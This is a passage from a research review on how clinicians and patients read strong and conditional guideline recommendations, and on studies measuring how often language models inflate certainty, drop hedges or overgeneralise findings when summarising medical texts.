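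Presentation can also change decisions when the evidence stays the same. In a randomised experiment in Mexico, researchers asked 216 paediatricians and residents whether they would use an anti-diarrhoeal drug for a child with diarrhoea. The participants then read a recommendation that presented the same evidence but was graded under one of four systems. On a 10-centimetre scale, those who saw the GRADE version changed their answer by 2.2 centimetres on average, while those who saw one of the three British systems changed theirs by about 0.3 centimetres or less. The larger change does not prove that the GRADE group understood the evidence better.

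### From "weak" to "conditional"

The interviews by Santesso and colleagues give the closest view of how clinicians come to misread recommendations. To develop a one-page summary format for recommendations on the care of children with cancer, the researchers interviewed 33 professionals in the United States, including 11 physicians and 11 nurses. They held seven rounds of interviews and revised the format after each. In most rounds, each participant read one strong and one weak recommendation while thinking aloud, then chose one of four courses of action: provide the care, do not provide it, probably provide it or probably do not provide it.

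Over the first six rounds, 24 of 28 participants chose the right action for the strong recommendation, but only 15 did for the weak one. Some thought "weak" described the quality of the advice. They called a weak recommendation "a failure" or "no better than a random recommendation", and said they would be less likely to follow it. GRADE's developers had feared this misunderstanding when they offered alternatives to the word.

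Several remedies failed. A sentence explaining that a weak recommendation applies to most patients but may depend on circumstances or values made no difference. Filled and faded circles looked like bullet points, and "we suggest" left people unsure what the panel intended. For the seventh round, the researchers revised the definitions of both grades and replaced "weak" with "conditional", which one participant said "just sounds more legitimate". All five participants in that round chose correctly.

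The evidence for replacing "weak" with "conditional" is more limited than the result suggests. The definitions changed at the same time, and participants in the last round discussed the conditional summary without a strong one to compare it with. There were also only five of them. If each had been as likely to answer correctly as earlier participants, all five would have done so about 4% of the time. That makes luck unlikely, but in the fourth round, which still used "weak", all five participants had also answered correctly before the score fell to two and then one. What participants said about the two words is better evidence than the score. In the residents' trial, "we conditionally recommend" was not clearly better than "we suggest", so the word may need a definition beside it to have any effect.

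Participants also struggled when the strength of a recommendation did not match the certainty of the evidence. They asked why a weak recommendation was based on high-quality evidence, or a strong one on moderate-quality evidence. Details about the studies' limitations helped, but Santesso and colleagues warn that readers may use these details to make up their own rating of the evidence. A model that reports both ratings accurately may therefore confuse clinicians unless it explains why they differ.

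### Would evidence alone be better?

If clinicians interpret conditional recommendations so differently, a model could leave them out and summarise the evidence instead. Some critics of guidelines favour a similar approach, especially when the evidence is poor. Neumann, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2018), in *Do clinicians want recommendations?*, tested this approach with 496 clinicians in 10 countries, mostly in internal or family medicine. Each clinician read two scenarios, either both about strong recommendations or both about weak ones, and all based on evidence of low or very low certainty. One scenario came with only a summary of the evidence, and the other also included the panel's recommendation.

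Of the clinicians who read scenarios with strong recommendations, 86% preferred to have the recommendation alongside the evidence, as did 81% of those who read scenarios with weak ones. Many of the researchers belonged to the group that develops GRADE, but the margins are too large for that affiliation to explain much of the preference.

In most groups, fewer than half of the clinicians who read the evidence summaries answered all four questions about the evidence correctly. Adding a recommendation did not improve their understanding, and in one scenario it seemed to reduce it. In that scenario, which asked whether long-distance travellers at higher risk of blood clots should wear compression stockings, 57% answered everything correctly without the recommendation and 44% with it. Some clinicians may have paid less attention to the numbers when they saw the recommendation.

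Recommendations changed what clinicians intended to do. One scenario concerned oseltamivir, an antiviral drug, for otherwise healthy people with avian flu. Of the clinicians who read the panel's strong recommendation, 79% would recommend the drug, compared with 54% of those who saw only the evidence. The share who thought that the benefits clearly outweighed the harms also rose, from 10% to 29%, although both groups had the same evidence. Some clinicians evidently treat a strong recommendation as information about how well a treatment works. A model that presented a conditional recommendation as strong could therefore make a doctor overestimate the benefit, even if it described the evidence correctly. The other strong recommendation, on aspirin for people with a clotting tendency but no symptoms, had a smaller effect.

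Neumann and colleagues did not analyse what clinicians would do in the scenarios with weak recommendations because several courses of action would be valid. The trial therefore shows that clinicians want conditional recommendations, but it does not show how they use them.

### A baseline for models

The participants in these studies only read graded advice, whereas a model summarises it for someone else. To find out whether models relay guidelines better than doctors do, researchers would have to give both the same recommendations to summarise. The studies do provide a baseline for readers, because they show how well clinicians can tell the grades apart when they have the panel's own version in front of them.

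At a minimum, clinicians who read a model's version should distinguish strong from conditional recommendations as well as clinicians who read the original. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning clinicians to one version or the other and asking how many patients they would treat. If the gap between answers for strong and conditional recommendations were smaller among the model's readers, the model would have lost information, however closely its wording matched the panel's. The gap can be large, as it was in Griebenow and colleagues' survey (42 points), but that figure should not be a target because the respondents had no particular patient or treatment in mind.

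The number of patients a clinician would treat doesn't fully measure whether they understood conditional advice, because no number is correct. Researchers can test this more directly by asking whether a well-informed patient could reasonably make the other choice. A clinician who says yes has understood the recommendation, whatever they would personally advise. Researchers should also score advice for and against a treatment separately, because many clinicians read negative advice strictly, and this could hide a model's effect on positive advice.

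Changes to individual words deserve more tolerance. Replacing "should" with "is indicated" is not a clear error when experienced readers disagree about which is more binding, but replacing "may consider" with "must" clearly is. Dropping the words "strong recommendation" or "conditional recommendation" is also serious, even if the verb is kept, because clinicians seem to recognise the grade best when it is named.

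This baseline is low, since nearly half of the professionals whom Santesso and colleagues interviewed in the first six rounds misread the weak recommendation, even in a format designed to be clear. A model that copied "we suggest" word for word would do no worse than the guideline, but it could easily do better by naming the grade and explaining it. The researchers who ran the residents' trial similarly urged guideline developers to make the link between wording and strength explicit.

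## What patients and the public take from graded advice

Many patients do not know that guidelines exist. In *Perceptions and Attitudes of People With Cancer and Diabetes Towards Patient Guidelines*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 400 people at four hospitals in Beijing and Shenzhen and found that only 26.5% had heard of guidelines written for patients. Meanwhile, about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, according to an OpenAI figure cited by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Directional AI Advice*. A chatbot's answer may therefore be the only version of a recommendation that a patient sees.

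There is little research on how lay people read grades. Holger Schünemann, who co-chairs the group that develops GRADE, told a conference that there had been "very little work" on presenting recommendations to the public (Schünemann (2023), in *Effectiveness & user experience of digital plain language recommendations*). The evidence is mainly one small trial of symbols, several sets of interviews and a few trials of plain language. None of these studies tested whether people can tell strong from conditional advice after a language model has relayed it.

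### Symbols and codes

*Symbols were superior to numbers for presenting strength of recommendations* (Akl, Maroun and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised questionnaire study that compared symbols with numbers and letters among 84 people in a community health education programme. Participants understood the symbols far better (74% vs. 14%). The study was small, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Most patients, like the physicians Brandt and colleagues tested, would therefore learn little from a chatbot that gave only a number or letter code.

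Other symbols have had mixed results. The Scottish Intercollegiate Guidelines Network (SIGN), Scotland's main guideline producer, marks its advice to the public with a thumbs up, a tick or a question mark, each with a short text label. *User testing of a Scottish Intercollegiate Guideline Network public guideline* (Fearns, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports that 14 mothers of autistic children found these icons clear. Yan and colleagues showed similar icons to patients in China, and some patients found them hard to understand or misread them.

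The Scottish mothers could tell from the symbols that SIGN recommended one option more strongly than another, but most did not understand why a guideline needs different levels. One asked why SIGN would use research that was not of good quality. Most of these mothers were well educated, and many volunteered in autism groups, so other readers may find grades even more puzzling.

### What patients think the grade describes

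Fearns, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *What do patients and the public know about clinical practice guidelines*, held nine focus groups with 62 people, nearly all in Scotland, and interviewed four people who were homeless. Participants reacted badly to the word "weak" itself, whatever it was supposed to mean. They understood that the panel endorsed a weak recommendation less firmly than a strong one, but they explained this in three ways:

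- the treatment does not work well
- the evidence is of low quality
- the panel is unsure of its advice

The third explanation is partly right, since strength does reflect the panel's confidence. But a patient would not learn from any of the three that the right choice may depend on what they care about. Participants wanted the guideline to replace the word "weak" with the reasons for the uncertainty.

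Readers may also take a lower grade as permission to ignore the advice. *Improving the user experience of patient versions of clinical guidelines* (Fearns, Graham and colleagues, 2016) describes how 14 people, all but one of whom had glaucoma, responded to a draft SIGN booklet about the condition. The booklet had two levels of positive recommendation, one based on research and the other on clinical experience. Readers generally assumed that the lower level was less important. A third label, "not enough evidence", left them unsure what to do. One said that she would not follow such a recommendation and "wouldn't worry about it either". That label is closer to the USPSTF's I grade than to a conditional recommendation. A model that relays conditional advice as "there isn't enough evidence" could therefore lead patients to dismiss a treatment that most informed people would choose.

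Strong recommendations cause different misunderstandings. Some of the patients Yan and colleagues interviewed thought a strong recommendation meant they were seriously ill or needed urgent treatment. One said they would reject a strong recommendation for a minor ailment because the guideline "must be scaring you". Yan and colleagues suggest this interpretation is partly cultural, since strong language in Chinese often signals severity or urgency. Other patients took the grade as a rating of the treatment's quality and wanted to see only strong recommendations.

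In the survey, 40.75% of patients said that a recommendation's strength would influence whether they adopted it, and another 29% said they would follow only strong recommendations. A further 23% said that strength would make no difference. Yan and colleagues later describe the first two groups as patients who found grades helpful when someone explained the reasons, but the results show only that the grade would affect these patients' decisions, possibly for the wrong reasons. Wording a conditional recommendation like a strong one could lead the 29% to accept a treatment they would otherwise refuse, while labelling it accurately without an explanation could put them off a treatment that suits them.

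Two of the interviews show how a grade can change a patient's choice. One patient would have preferred a different diet from the one a guideline recommended, but would give it up if the recommendation was strong, because "your own preferences don't determine the science". That is a reasonable response to a strong recommendation. But if the recommendation was conditional and a chatbot had made it sound strong, the patient would be giving up a preference that the panel meant to be taken into account.

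The other patient was on a neutropenic diet, which restricts foods that might carry germs, during cancer treatment. The interviewers showed her a weak, or conditional, recommendation against the diet. At first it confused her and made her doubt whether to continue the diet. After they explained what "weak" meant and why the panel had chosen it, she understood that the advice would not suit everyone, because people tolerate foods differently, and she felt more confident in her choice. A chatbot could easily offer such an explanation, but one interview cannot show how often it would work.

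Not everyone wants the choice that a conditional recommendation leaves open. About a third of the surveyed patients (32.25%) wanted a guideline to help them decide independently. Another 28.75% wanted enough information to follow the decision but preferred not to make it alone, and 25% would rather rely on their doctor. In the Scottish focus groups, one participant described a friend who received a lot of information, then had to choose a treatment and asked, "why are they putting it back on me?" For such patients, "it's up to you" is a poor translation of "conditional", because they also need to know which option the panel favoured and that they can decide with a clinician.

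### Whether plain language helps

One research group ran three randomised trials that compared plain-language versions of COVID-19 recommendations with the originals. Sayfi, Charide and colleagues (2024) studied adults in *A multimethods randomized trial found that plain language versions improved adults understanding*. *Plain Language vs Standard Format for Youth Understanding of COVID-19 Recommendations* (2023) recruited people aged 15 to 24, and *Knowledge mobilization of covid-19 evidence-based health recommendations for parents* recruited parents. Each participant read one version of one recommendation and answered seven questions about it.

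| Readers | Participants | Gain in correct answers with the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 488 | 19.8 percentage points for a World Health Organization recommendation; 3.9 points for a US one (not statistically significant) |
| Aged 15 to 24 | 268 | 5.2 points (not statistically significant) |
| Parents | 241 | 9 points (3.96 vs. 3.33 questions out of 7) |

Plain language helped some readers, but even parents who read the plain version answered little more than half of the questions correctly. The trials also provide little evidence about grades. The protocol, *Knowledge mobilization activities to support decision-making by youth, parents, and adults* (Charide, Stallwood and colleagues, 2023), defines understanding as grasping key content, such as the year of publication, the purpose of the recommendation and whether it is for or against an action. These examples do not include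 strength, so a reader could score well on such questions without knowing whether the advice was strong or conditional.

Adults who had not already followed the recommendation rated their intention to do so 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale after reading the plain version, but their understanding clearly improved for only one of the two recommendations. The young people's intentions did not change significantly. If plain wording does make people readier to act, that is welcome when the advice is strong, but when it is conditional, fewer people could end up asking whether the treatment suits them.

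Shortening a text does not guarantee better understanding either. In March 2020, *A randomized controlled trial to test the effect of simplified guidance* compared the seven-page British guidance on self-isolation with a three-page version, with and without pictures. Among 1,845 people, readers of the original averaged 4.27 correct answers out of 6, compared with 4.20 for the short version without pictures and 4.13 for the one with pictures.

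Chatbots can also adapt an explanation to the reader. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 50 Americans without medical training to read expert-written summaries of medical research. Participants then asked a chatbot about other studies and read summaries it tailored to their interests. Their average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the chatbot. Thirteen people scored lower with the chatbot, and practice may explain part of the average gain because everyone read the expert summaries first. The comprehension questions covered research findings, not recommendations, so the experiment did not test whether personalised summaries preserve a recommendation's grade.

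In the same study, participants' ratings of the summaries, including for clarity and ease of understanding, barely correlated with how much they understood. Asking patients whether a chatbot explained a recommendation clearly is therefore a poor way to find out whether they understood that they had a choice.

### Statements with no stated limits

Linguists call a statement such as "the treatment helps" a generic, because it does not specify how many people the treatment helps, or which ones. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how lay people, scientists and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, interpreted generics about scientific findings, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Lay people judged the findings more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still.

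A scientist may therefore write a generic statement with exceptions in mind, and a lay reader may not infer them. A model could widen this gap if it interprets the statement even more broadly and summarises it without stating the exceptions. Peters and colleagues warn of this risk, but a model's rating of a sentence does not show how the model would rewrite it.

Changing the grammar may not be enough to make readers more cautious. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025), readers rated generic health headlines as only slightly more generalisable than headlines with the word "some", and no more generalisable than past-tense headlines. The researchers conclude that writers must state explicitly that a finding is not universal. This is compatible with what Peters and colleagues found, because their study compared readers rather than wordings.

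Both studies concern factual claims rather than advice. A reader can wrongly take "statins reduce cardiovascular events" to apply to everyone without concluding that everyone should take statins. But a recommendation reduced to "people with this allergy should have oral immunotherapy" also leaves out its exceptions. If patients read it as broadly as they read generic findings, they will assume that it includes them. The headline experiment suggests that an accurate restatement should make the limit explicit, for example by saying that many informed people would decide against the treatment.

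### From altered wording to altered choices

Clinicians intend to treat far more patients after a strong recommendation than after a weak one. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on patients, giving them the same advice in a version that keeps the difference between strong and conditional recommendations and a version that loses it, and the closest experiment on altered summaries involved shopping.

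Researchers at the University of California San Diego found that language models changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of their summaries. They then had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or model-written summaries of those reviews. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that the summaries made readers 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

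That figure does not describe the effect of a typical summary, because the researchers chose examples in which the model had drastically changed the framing, for instance from negative to positive. Flattening is usually subtler, since it makes advice firmer without reversing its direction. Most of the six models were also small or old, including GPT-3.5, so today's leading models may alter sentiment less often.

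Shoppers, like patients, may rely on a summary and never check the original. But a headlamp is cheap, and a buyer who regrets it can usually return it. Patients have more reason to check what they read, and many treatments need a doctor's agreement, which gives the doctor a chance to correct the chatbot. Abeer Alessa, who led the study, thinks the effect could be much larger when more is at stake. It could equally be smaller if people take more care.

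In a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital, Chen and colleagues randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. But when it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time.

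Patients' care changed in the same directions. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Of the patients who were offered the chatbot, 17% used it. Chen and colleagues estimate that among those who did, the prescription share fell by 27 points and the testing share rose by 16. The changes occurred mainly among patients whose doctors described themselves as open to patients' input, so seeing a doctor does not always undo the effect of what a chatbot has told the patient.

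The experiment compared patients who had a chatbot with patients who did not, so it cannot isolate the effect of wording. Doctors also reported that patients who had used the chatbot described their symptoms more clearly, which could have changed what the doctors ordered. To measure the effect of flattening, researchers would need to give every patient a chatbot and vary only how firmly it relayed the same recommendation.

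Patients with access to the chatbot also reported less satisfaction with their visit and less intention to follow the doctor's advice, though the survey samples were small and some estimates were imprecise. Advice that loses the difference between strong and conditional recommendations could add to these problems, because a patient who arrives believing that a guideline requires a treatment may mistake a doctor's offer of a choice for poor care.

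## Whether models make claims sound more certain

Language models often make claims sound more certain than the source did, but estimates of how often vary widely depending on how it is measured. Most of the evidence comes from three studies. Belem and colleagues compared the certainty of sentences before and after a model rewrote them. Du and colleagues checked whether diagnoses in hospital documents kept their hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for summaries that stated results more broadly than the original paper had. None of the three used clinical guidelines, and only Peters and Chin-Yee counted anything related to advice.

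### Comparing the certainty of two texts

As a rate, certainty distortion is the share of rewrites that sound more or less certain than their source. Suppose c(x) is how certain a text x sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change in one rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

and the rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. A positive δ is inflation and a negative δ is deflation.

Measuring c is difficult. Belem and colleagues first tried automatic scorers that rate one text at a time. One of them gave a sentence 0.997 out of 1 with "suggested" and 0.999 with "strongly support", so it could barely register an increase. The researchers therefore gave both texts to a model, gpt-5.4-mini, and asked which one presented its main finding more confidently. The prompt did not reveal which text was the original, and the five possible answers ranged from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". Because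 the order of the texts can affect a model's answer, the researchers asked again with the order reversed. If the two answers favoured different texts, they counted the pair as unchanged.

To see whether the model's judgements matched people's, the researchers asked 129 American adults with university degrees to compare 240 pairs in the same way. These people often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was about 0.25. The model's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.47, while a typical person's answers correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.34. The model is therefore at least as good a judge as one more person would be. That is a modest standard, because one person's answer is a poor guide to another's. All the pairs came from scientific findings, so nobody has checked the model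 against human readers of radiology reports.

The researchers also tested the method on pairs for which they knew the right answer. An earlier version of the prompt correctly identified 99 of 100 sentences they had made less certain and 91 of 100 they had made more certain. But when they tested it on 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it wrongly marked nine as more certain and four as less certain. The final version offers more answers to choose from and may produce fewer such errors. Even so, a measured distortion rate of 10% or 15% could be largely error.

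### Changes in single sentences

The main experiment used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which the researchers chose because they contained hedges. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings for *The New York Times* and simplified the radiology sentences for a patient. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty of the source, and the last two show how many rewrites raised certainty for each one that lowered it.

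| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients | Inflated per deflated, science | Inflated per deflated, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
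| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In both science and radiology, Claude, Gemini and Qwen inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it. The exceptions were the smallest GPT model and Llama, which inflated and deflated certainty about equally often in science sentences. Llama mostly deflated certainty in radiology sentences.

Sentences that originally had many hedges changed most. All the models except gpt-5.4-nano inflated 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings, and the models inflated roughly 25% to 30% of the least certain radiology sentences. One paper used "appears to" when describing the effect of specialty culture and peer influence on how doctors prescribe antibiotics, but Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the decision "is heavily influenced" by them.

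Most of the changes were small. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs in which one text was "clearly" more certain, the rate for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still inflated more often than they deflated, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Human judges agreed so little that some readers would probably not notice many of the slight changes.

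The results also depend on the choice of judge. The researchers repeated the analysis with the best of the older scorers and found distortion in 25% to 42% of the science rewrites and 3% to 13% of the radiology rewrites. These figures are probably too low, because that scorer missed most of the increases in the controlled test. But by this measure Llama inflated 11.8% of its radiology paraphrases and deflated only 1.2%, which reverses its earlier result and makes it uncertain whether Llama is really an exception.

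Radiology sentences may have changed less often than scientific findings partly because the models had more freedom to keep the original wording. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings told the models to avoid copying phrases from the text, which forces a model to replace "may" or "suggests" with something else. The prompt for radiology sentences had no such rule, and the prompt for simplifying them told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

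### Why whole documents show lower rates

People usually ask a model to rewrite whole documents rather than single sentences, so Belem and colleagues had the same five models paraphrase or summarise 500 abstracts of academic papers, and paraphrase or simplify the full findings of 800 chest X-ray reports. A model then matched each claim in the rewrite to its source and compared the two. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims from abstracts, but in 2% to 5% of the sentences from X-ray reports.

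The rate for reports is low partly because most sentences in a full report are plain descriptions, such as "the right lung is clear", which contain little uncertainty to remove. Half of the single radiology sentences, by comparison, had hedges. A per-sentence rate also makes the risk to each patient look small. These reports average about six sentences, so if changes were spread evenly, a rate of 2% to 5% would alter at least one sentence in roughly one report in eight to one in four.

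In the abstracts, inflation was 3 to 11 times as common as deflation, a much larger imbalance than for single sentences. In the reports, the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 4.6. The researchers call these results initial evidence because they have not checked this version of the judge against human readers.

A guideline is more like these documents than like a list of hedged sentences, because it surrounds its recommendations with background and evidence. A model could preserve the certainty of nearly every sentence and still change it in the few that patients act on, so a useful test would score the recommendations separately.

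### Diagnoses that lose their hedges

Du and colleagues found much more frequent inflation in hospital documents, but their method leaves several questions open. They collected 1,200 documents, 200 from each of six types, including discharge diagnoses, radiology findings and pathology reports. A program using fixed rules searched for certain phrases and linked each one to the condition it described. The researchers sorted the resulting 9,184 pairs into five levels:

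- certain absent, as in "no evidence of pneumonia"
- probable, as in "likely pneumonia"
- possible, as in "possible pneumonia"
- indeterminate, as in "unclear"
- not asserted, for conditions that the doctor mentions only as something to check, as in "rule out pneumonia"

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b then wrote a short handover summary of each document for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. The table gives the range across the three models when the prompt did not include an instruction to preserve uncertainty.

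| Outcome | Handover summary | Patient version |
|---|---|---|
| Condition still mentioned | 50–55% | 33–48% |
| *Of the conditions still mentioned:* | | |
| Same level as the source | 43–46% | 34–39% |
| Stated as definite | 38–42% | 43–45% |
| Moved part of the way towards certainty | 5–6% | 4% |
| More hedged than the source | 2% | 1–2% |

Models therefore stated roughly two in five of the surviving items as definite and made almost none more tentative. A standard automatic measure of similarity in meaning did not reveal the problem. Every set of outputs scored between 82% and 85%.

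For each model and task, the outcomes in the table account for only 84% to 92% of the conditions still mentioned. Du and colleagues do not explain what happened to the rest, although their definitions seem to allow for every possibility. The gap is too small to overturn the main result, because even if every missing item had kept its original level, the share preserved would rise to only 50% to 55%.

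A more serious problem is that the results combine hedged diagnoses with firm denials. Of the 9,184 pairs, 3,233 are at the "certain absent" level, so about a third of the material contains no doubt that a model could remove. The paper gives the number of pairs at each level but not how many survived. In the best result, Gemini preserved 46% of the items in its handover summaries. If a third of all the items tested were firm denials, Gemini could have preserved anywhere from fewer than one in five of the hedges, if it kept every denial, to about 70%, if it kept none. Neither extreme is likely, but the reported results do not narrow the range.

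The researchers also describe how they looked for the condition in a model's output, but not how they decided which level of certainty the new wording expressed. If they searched for the same phrases as in the source documents, they would have missed many ordinary ways of expressing doubt. The full list in their appendix includes "might be" but not "might have", and "no evidence of" but not "did not find". A patient version that read "you might have pneumonia" could then count as a definite diagnosis. This would affect patient versions most, because they are supposed to replace clinical phrases with everyday ones.

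A similar problem may exaggerate the number of omissions. The program looked for the name of the condition, a variant of the name or a phrase with the same code in a medical dictionary, so it could have missed a plain-language description such as "a clot in the lung". Some omissions are also appropriate, since a handover summary has to leave things out. But the patient version was supposed to keep the meaning of the whole document, and even the best model kept fewer than half of the conditions in a form the program recognised.

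The labels in the source documents also contain errors. Two of the researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 891 pairs and judged 82% correct. Still, measurement error alone is unlikely to explain why definite statements outnumbered over-hedged ones by about 20 to 1. The study is good evidence that these models often remove hedges from diagnoses, but its figure of two in five is only a rough estimate.

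### Findings that become too broad

A summary can also overstate a result by applying it to too many people, which changes the claim's scope but not necessarily its certainty. In one trial of young people with type 2 diabetes, most of whom also took other medication, a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, leaving out the dose, the period and the comparison.

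Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, collecting 4,900 summaries in total. They classed a text as generalised if its conclusions included at least one of the following:

- a generic, such as "the treatment helps"
- a result in the present tense, such as "the drug reduces pain" where the paper had "reduced"
- advice for action, such as "doctors should consider the drug"

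A conclusion with none of these features counted as restricted. Whether a conclusion is restricted is easier to judge than how certain it is. A third coder, who did not know which texts came from models, classified 100 texts and agreed closely with the first two.

Overall, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high for summaries as for the original abstracts, but the models differed greatly. The table shows how many of each model's summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion when the researchers simply asked for a summary. Only 20 of the 100 abstracts had one.

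| Model | Summaries with a generalised conclusion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 |

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That recommendation is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the number of generalised conclusions from 20 to 40. The increase was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064), so the result is only weak evidence that the model does not tend to generalise conclusions.

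### Findings that become advice

The third feature in this classification, advice for action, is the only one in the three studies that concerns what people should do. In one example, an abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in people who already had heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" for them.

The models rarely added or removed advice. Peters and Chin-Yee report separate figures for the four oldest models, each of which summarised 200 abstracts. With the simple prompt, the models added advice to between 1.5% and 3% of the summaries and removed it from between 2% and 5%. All four removed advice slightly more often than they added it. Two GPT models were also given a prompt demanding accuracy, and with that prompt they added advice slightly more often than they removed it. The numbers are too small to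 establish a tendency in either direction, and the paper gives no such breakdown for the newer models.

This is weak evidence against the idea that models turn everything they read into instructions. It does not show whether they preserve the difference between strong and conditional recommendations, because the classification records only whether a text gives advice, not how firmly. A summary that changed "clinicians may consider the drug" to "clinicians must give the drug" would count as unchanged.

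One sentence in the data that Belem and colleagues used shows why a certainty score cannot fill this gap. The original said that longer exercise sessions are "recommended" as a person's capacity improves. A model's rewrite began "It is suggested that" and then said people "should aim" for them. The pairwise judge rated the original as more certain, but one of the older scorers rated the rewrite higher. In GRADE's vocabulary, moving from "recommend" to "suggest" weakens the advice, but "should" marks a strong recommendation. The rewrite therefore gives readers conflicting clues, and neither score can show how strong the advice is.

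### Is a broader summary a worse one?

The main objection to the study of generalised conclusions is that it uses abstracts as the standard of comparison. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that abstracts in leading medical journals are unusually cautious because authors write them to be brief and easy to defend. In their discussion sections, the same authors interpret their results and extend them to new settings, and readers expect a summary to do some of this too. Grawitch thinks the study shows that models depart from the wording of abstracts, but does not show which departures are exaggerations and which are reasonable inferences.

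Peters and Chin-Yee agree that broad claims are sometimes justified and even necessary, and they did not judge whether any particular claim was true. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get conclusions of the same scope as the original's, because its authors may have avoided a broader claim for lack of evidence. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters says that generalisation can seem helpful "until you realize it's changed the meaning of the original research".

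The objection matters more because readers seem to notice the difference between broad and narrow wording. In the later experiment by Peters and colleagues, participants rated past-tense versions of findings about a third of a point less widely applicable than generic ones on a five-point scale, and hedged versions slightly under a third of a point less. They also found past-tense versions a little more credible than generic ones, and hedged versions less credible. Readers can therefore see a claim as narrower without trusting it less, which is a reason to measure scope and certainty separately. The earlier experiment with health headlines found no difference in scope between generics and the past tense. Peters and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they also tested experts. Their averages also include answers from two models.

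Grawitch is right that a research summary may reasonably go beyond an abstract. The argument is much weaker for a guideline, because the panel has already interpreted the evidence and decided how firmly to recommend each action. A conditional recommendation gives no grounds for inferring a strong one, so a summary that presents it as strong contradicts the panel.

### Comparison with human writers

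Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the media inflate around 30% of scientific findings. To compare models with journalists, they applied their judge to published news sentences about the same 397 findings. The journalists' versions differed in certainty from the papers in 23.9% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the models' news rewrites.

The comparison was not controlled. The journalists may have had extra information, while the models had to rewrite a single sentence as a *New York Times* journalist would, which may have led them to imitate news style. The selection of findings could also favour the journalists. The researchers kept only findings whose news version scored at least 4 out of 5 for conveying the same information, which excluded the loosest human versions, but they did not filter the models' versions this way. A fair test would give people and models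 the same sentences and instructions.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries written by experts. All 100 of their full articles had summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for clinicians. The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a model's summary containing such conclusions were 4.85 times the odds for expert summaries of the same articles (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This answers part of Grawitch's objection, since the experts wrote useful summaries without broadening the conclusions much.

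An odds ratio of 4.85 means that the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', not that such conclusions were five times as common. If 40% of the expert summaries had contained one, for example, the models' rate would be about 76%, less than twice as high. The comparison covered only 600 model summaries, from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Live Science reported the result more broadly than the paper did. It said that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than experts to oversimplify findings, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, but no Llama model was compared with experts.

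The experts are also a demanding standard, because they know their field and write for doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices may exaggerate more. On this evidence, the three models generalise more than careful specialists do, but it is not known whether they are worse than the people who usually write patient leaflets or health news.

The models may have learned to overgeneralise from human writing, but Peters says in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that many of the original articles had no problematic generalisations, and that the models introduced them when summarising.

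### Repeated rewriting

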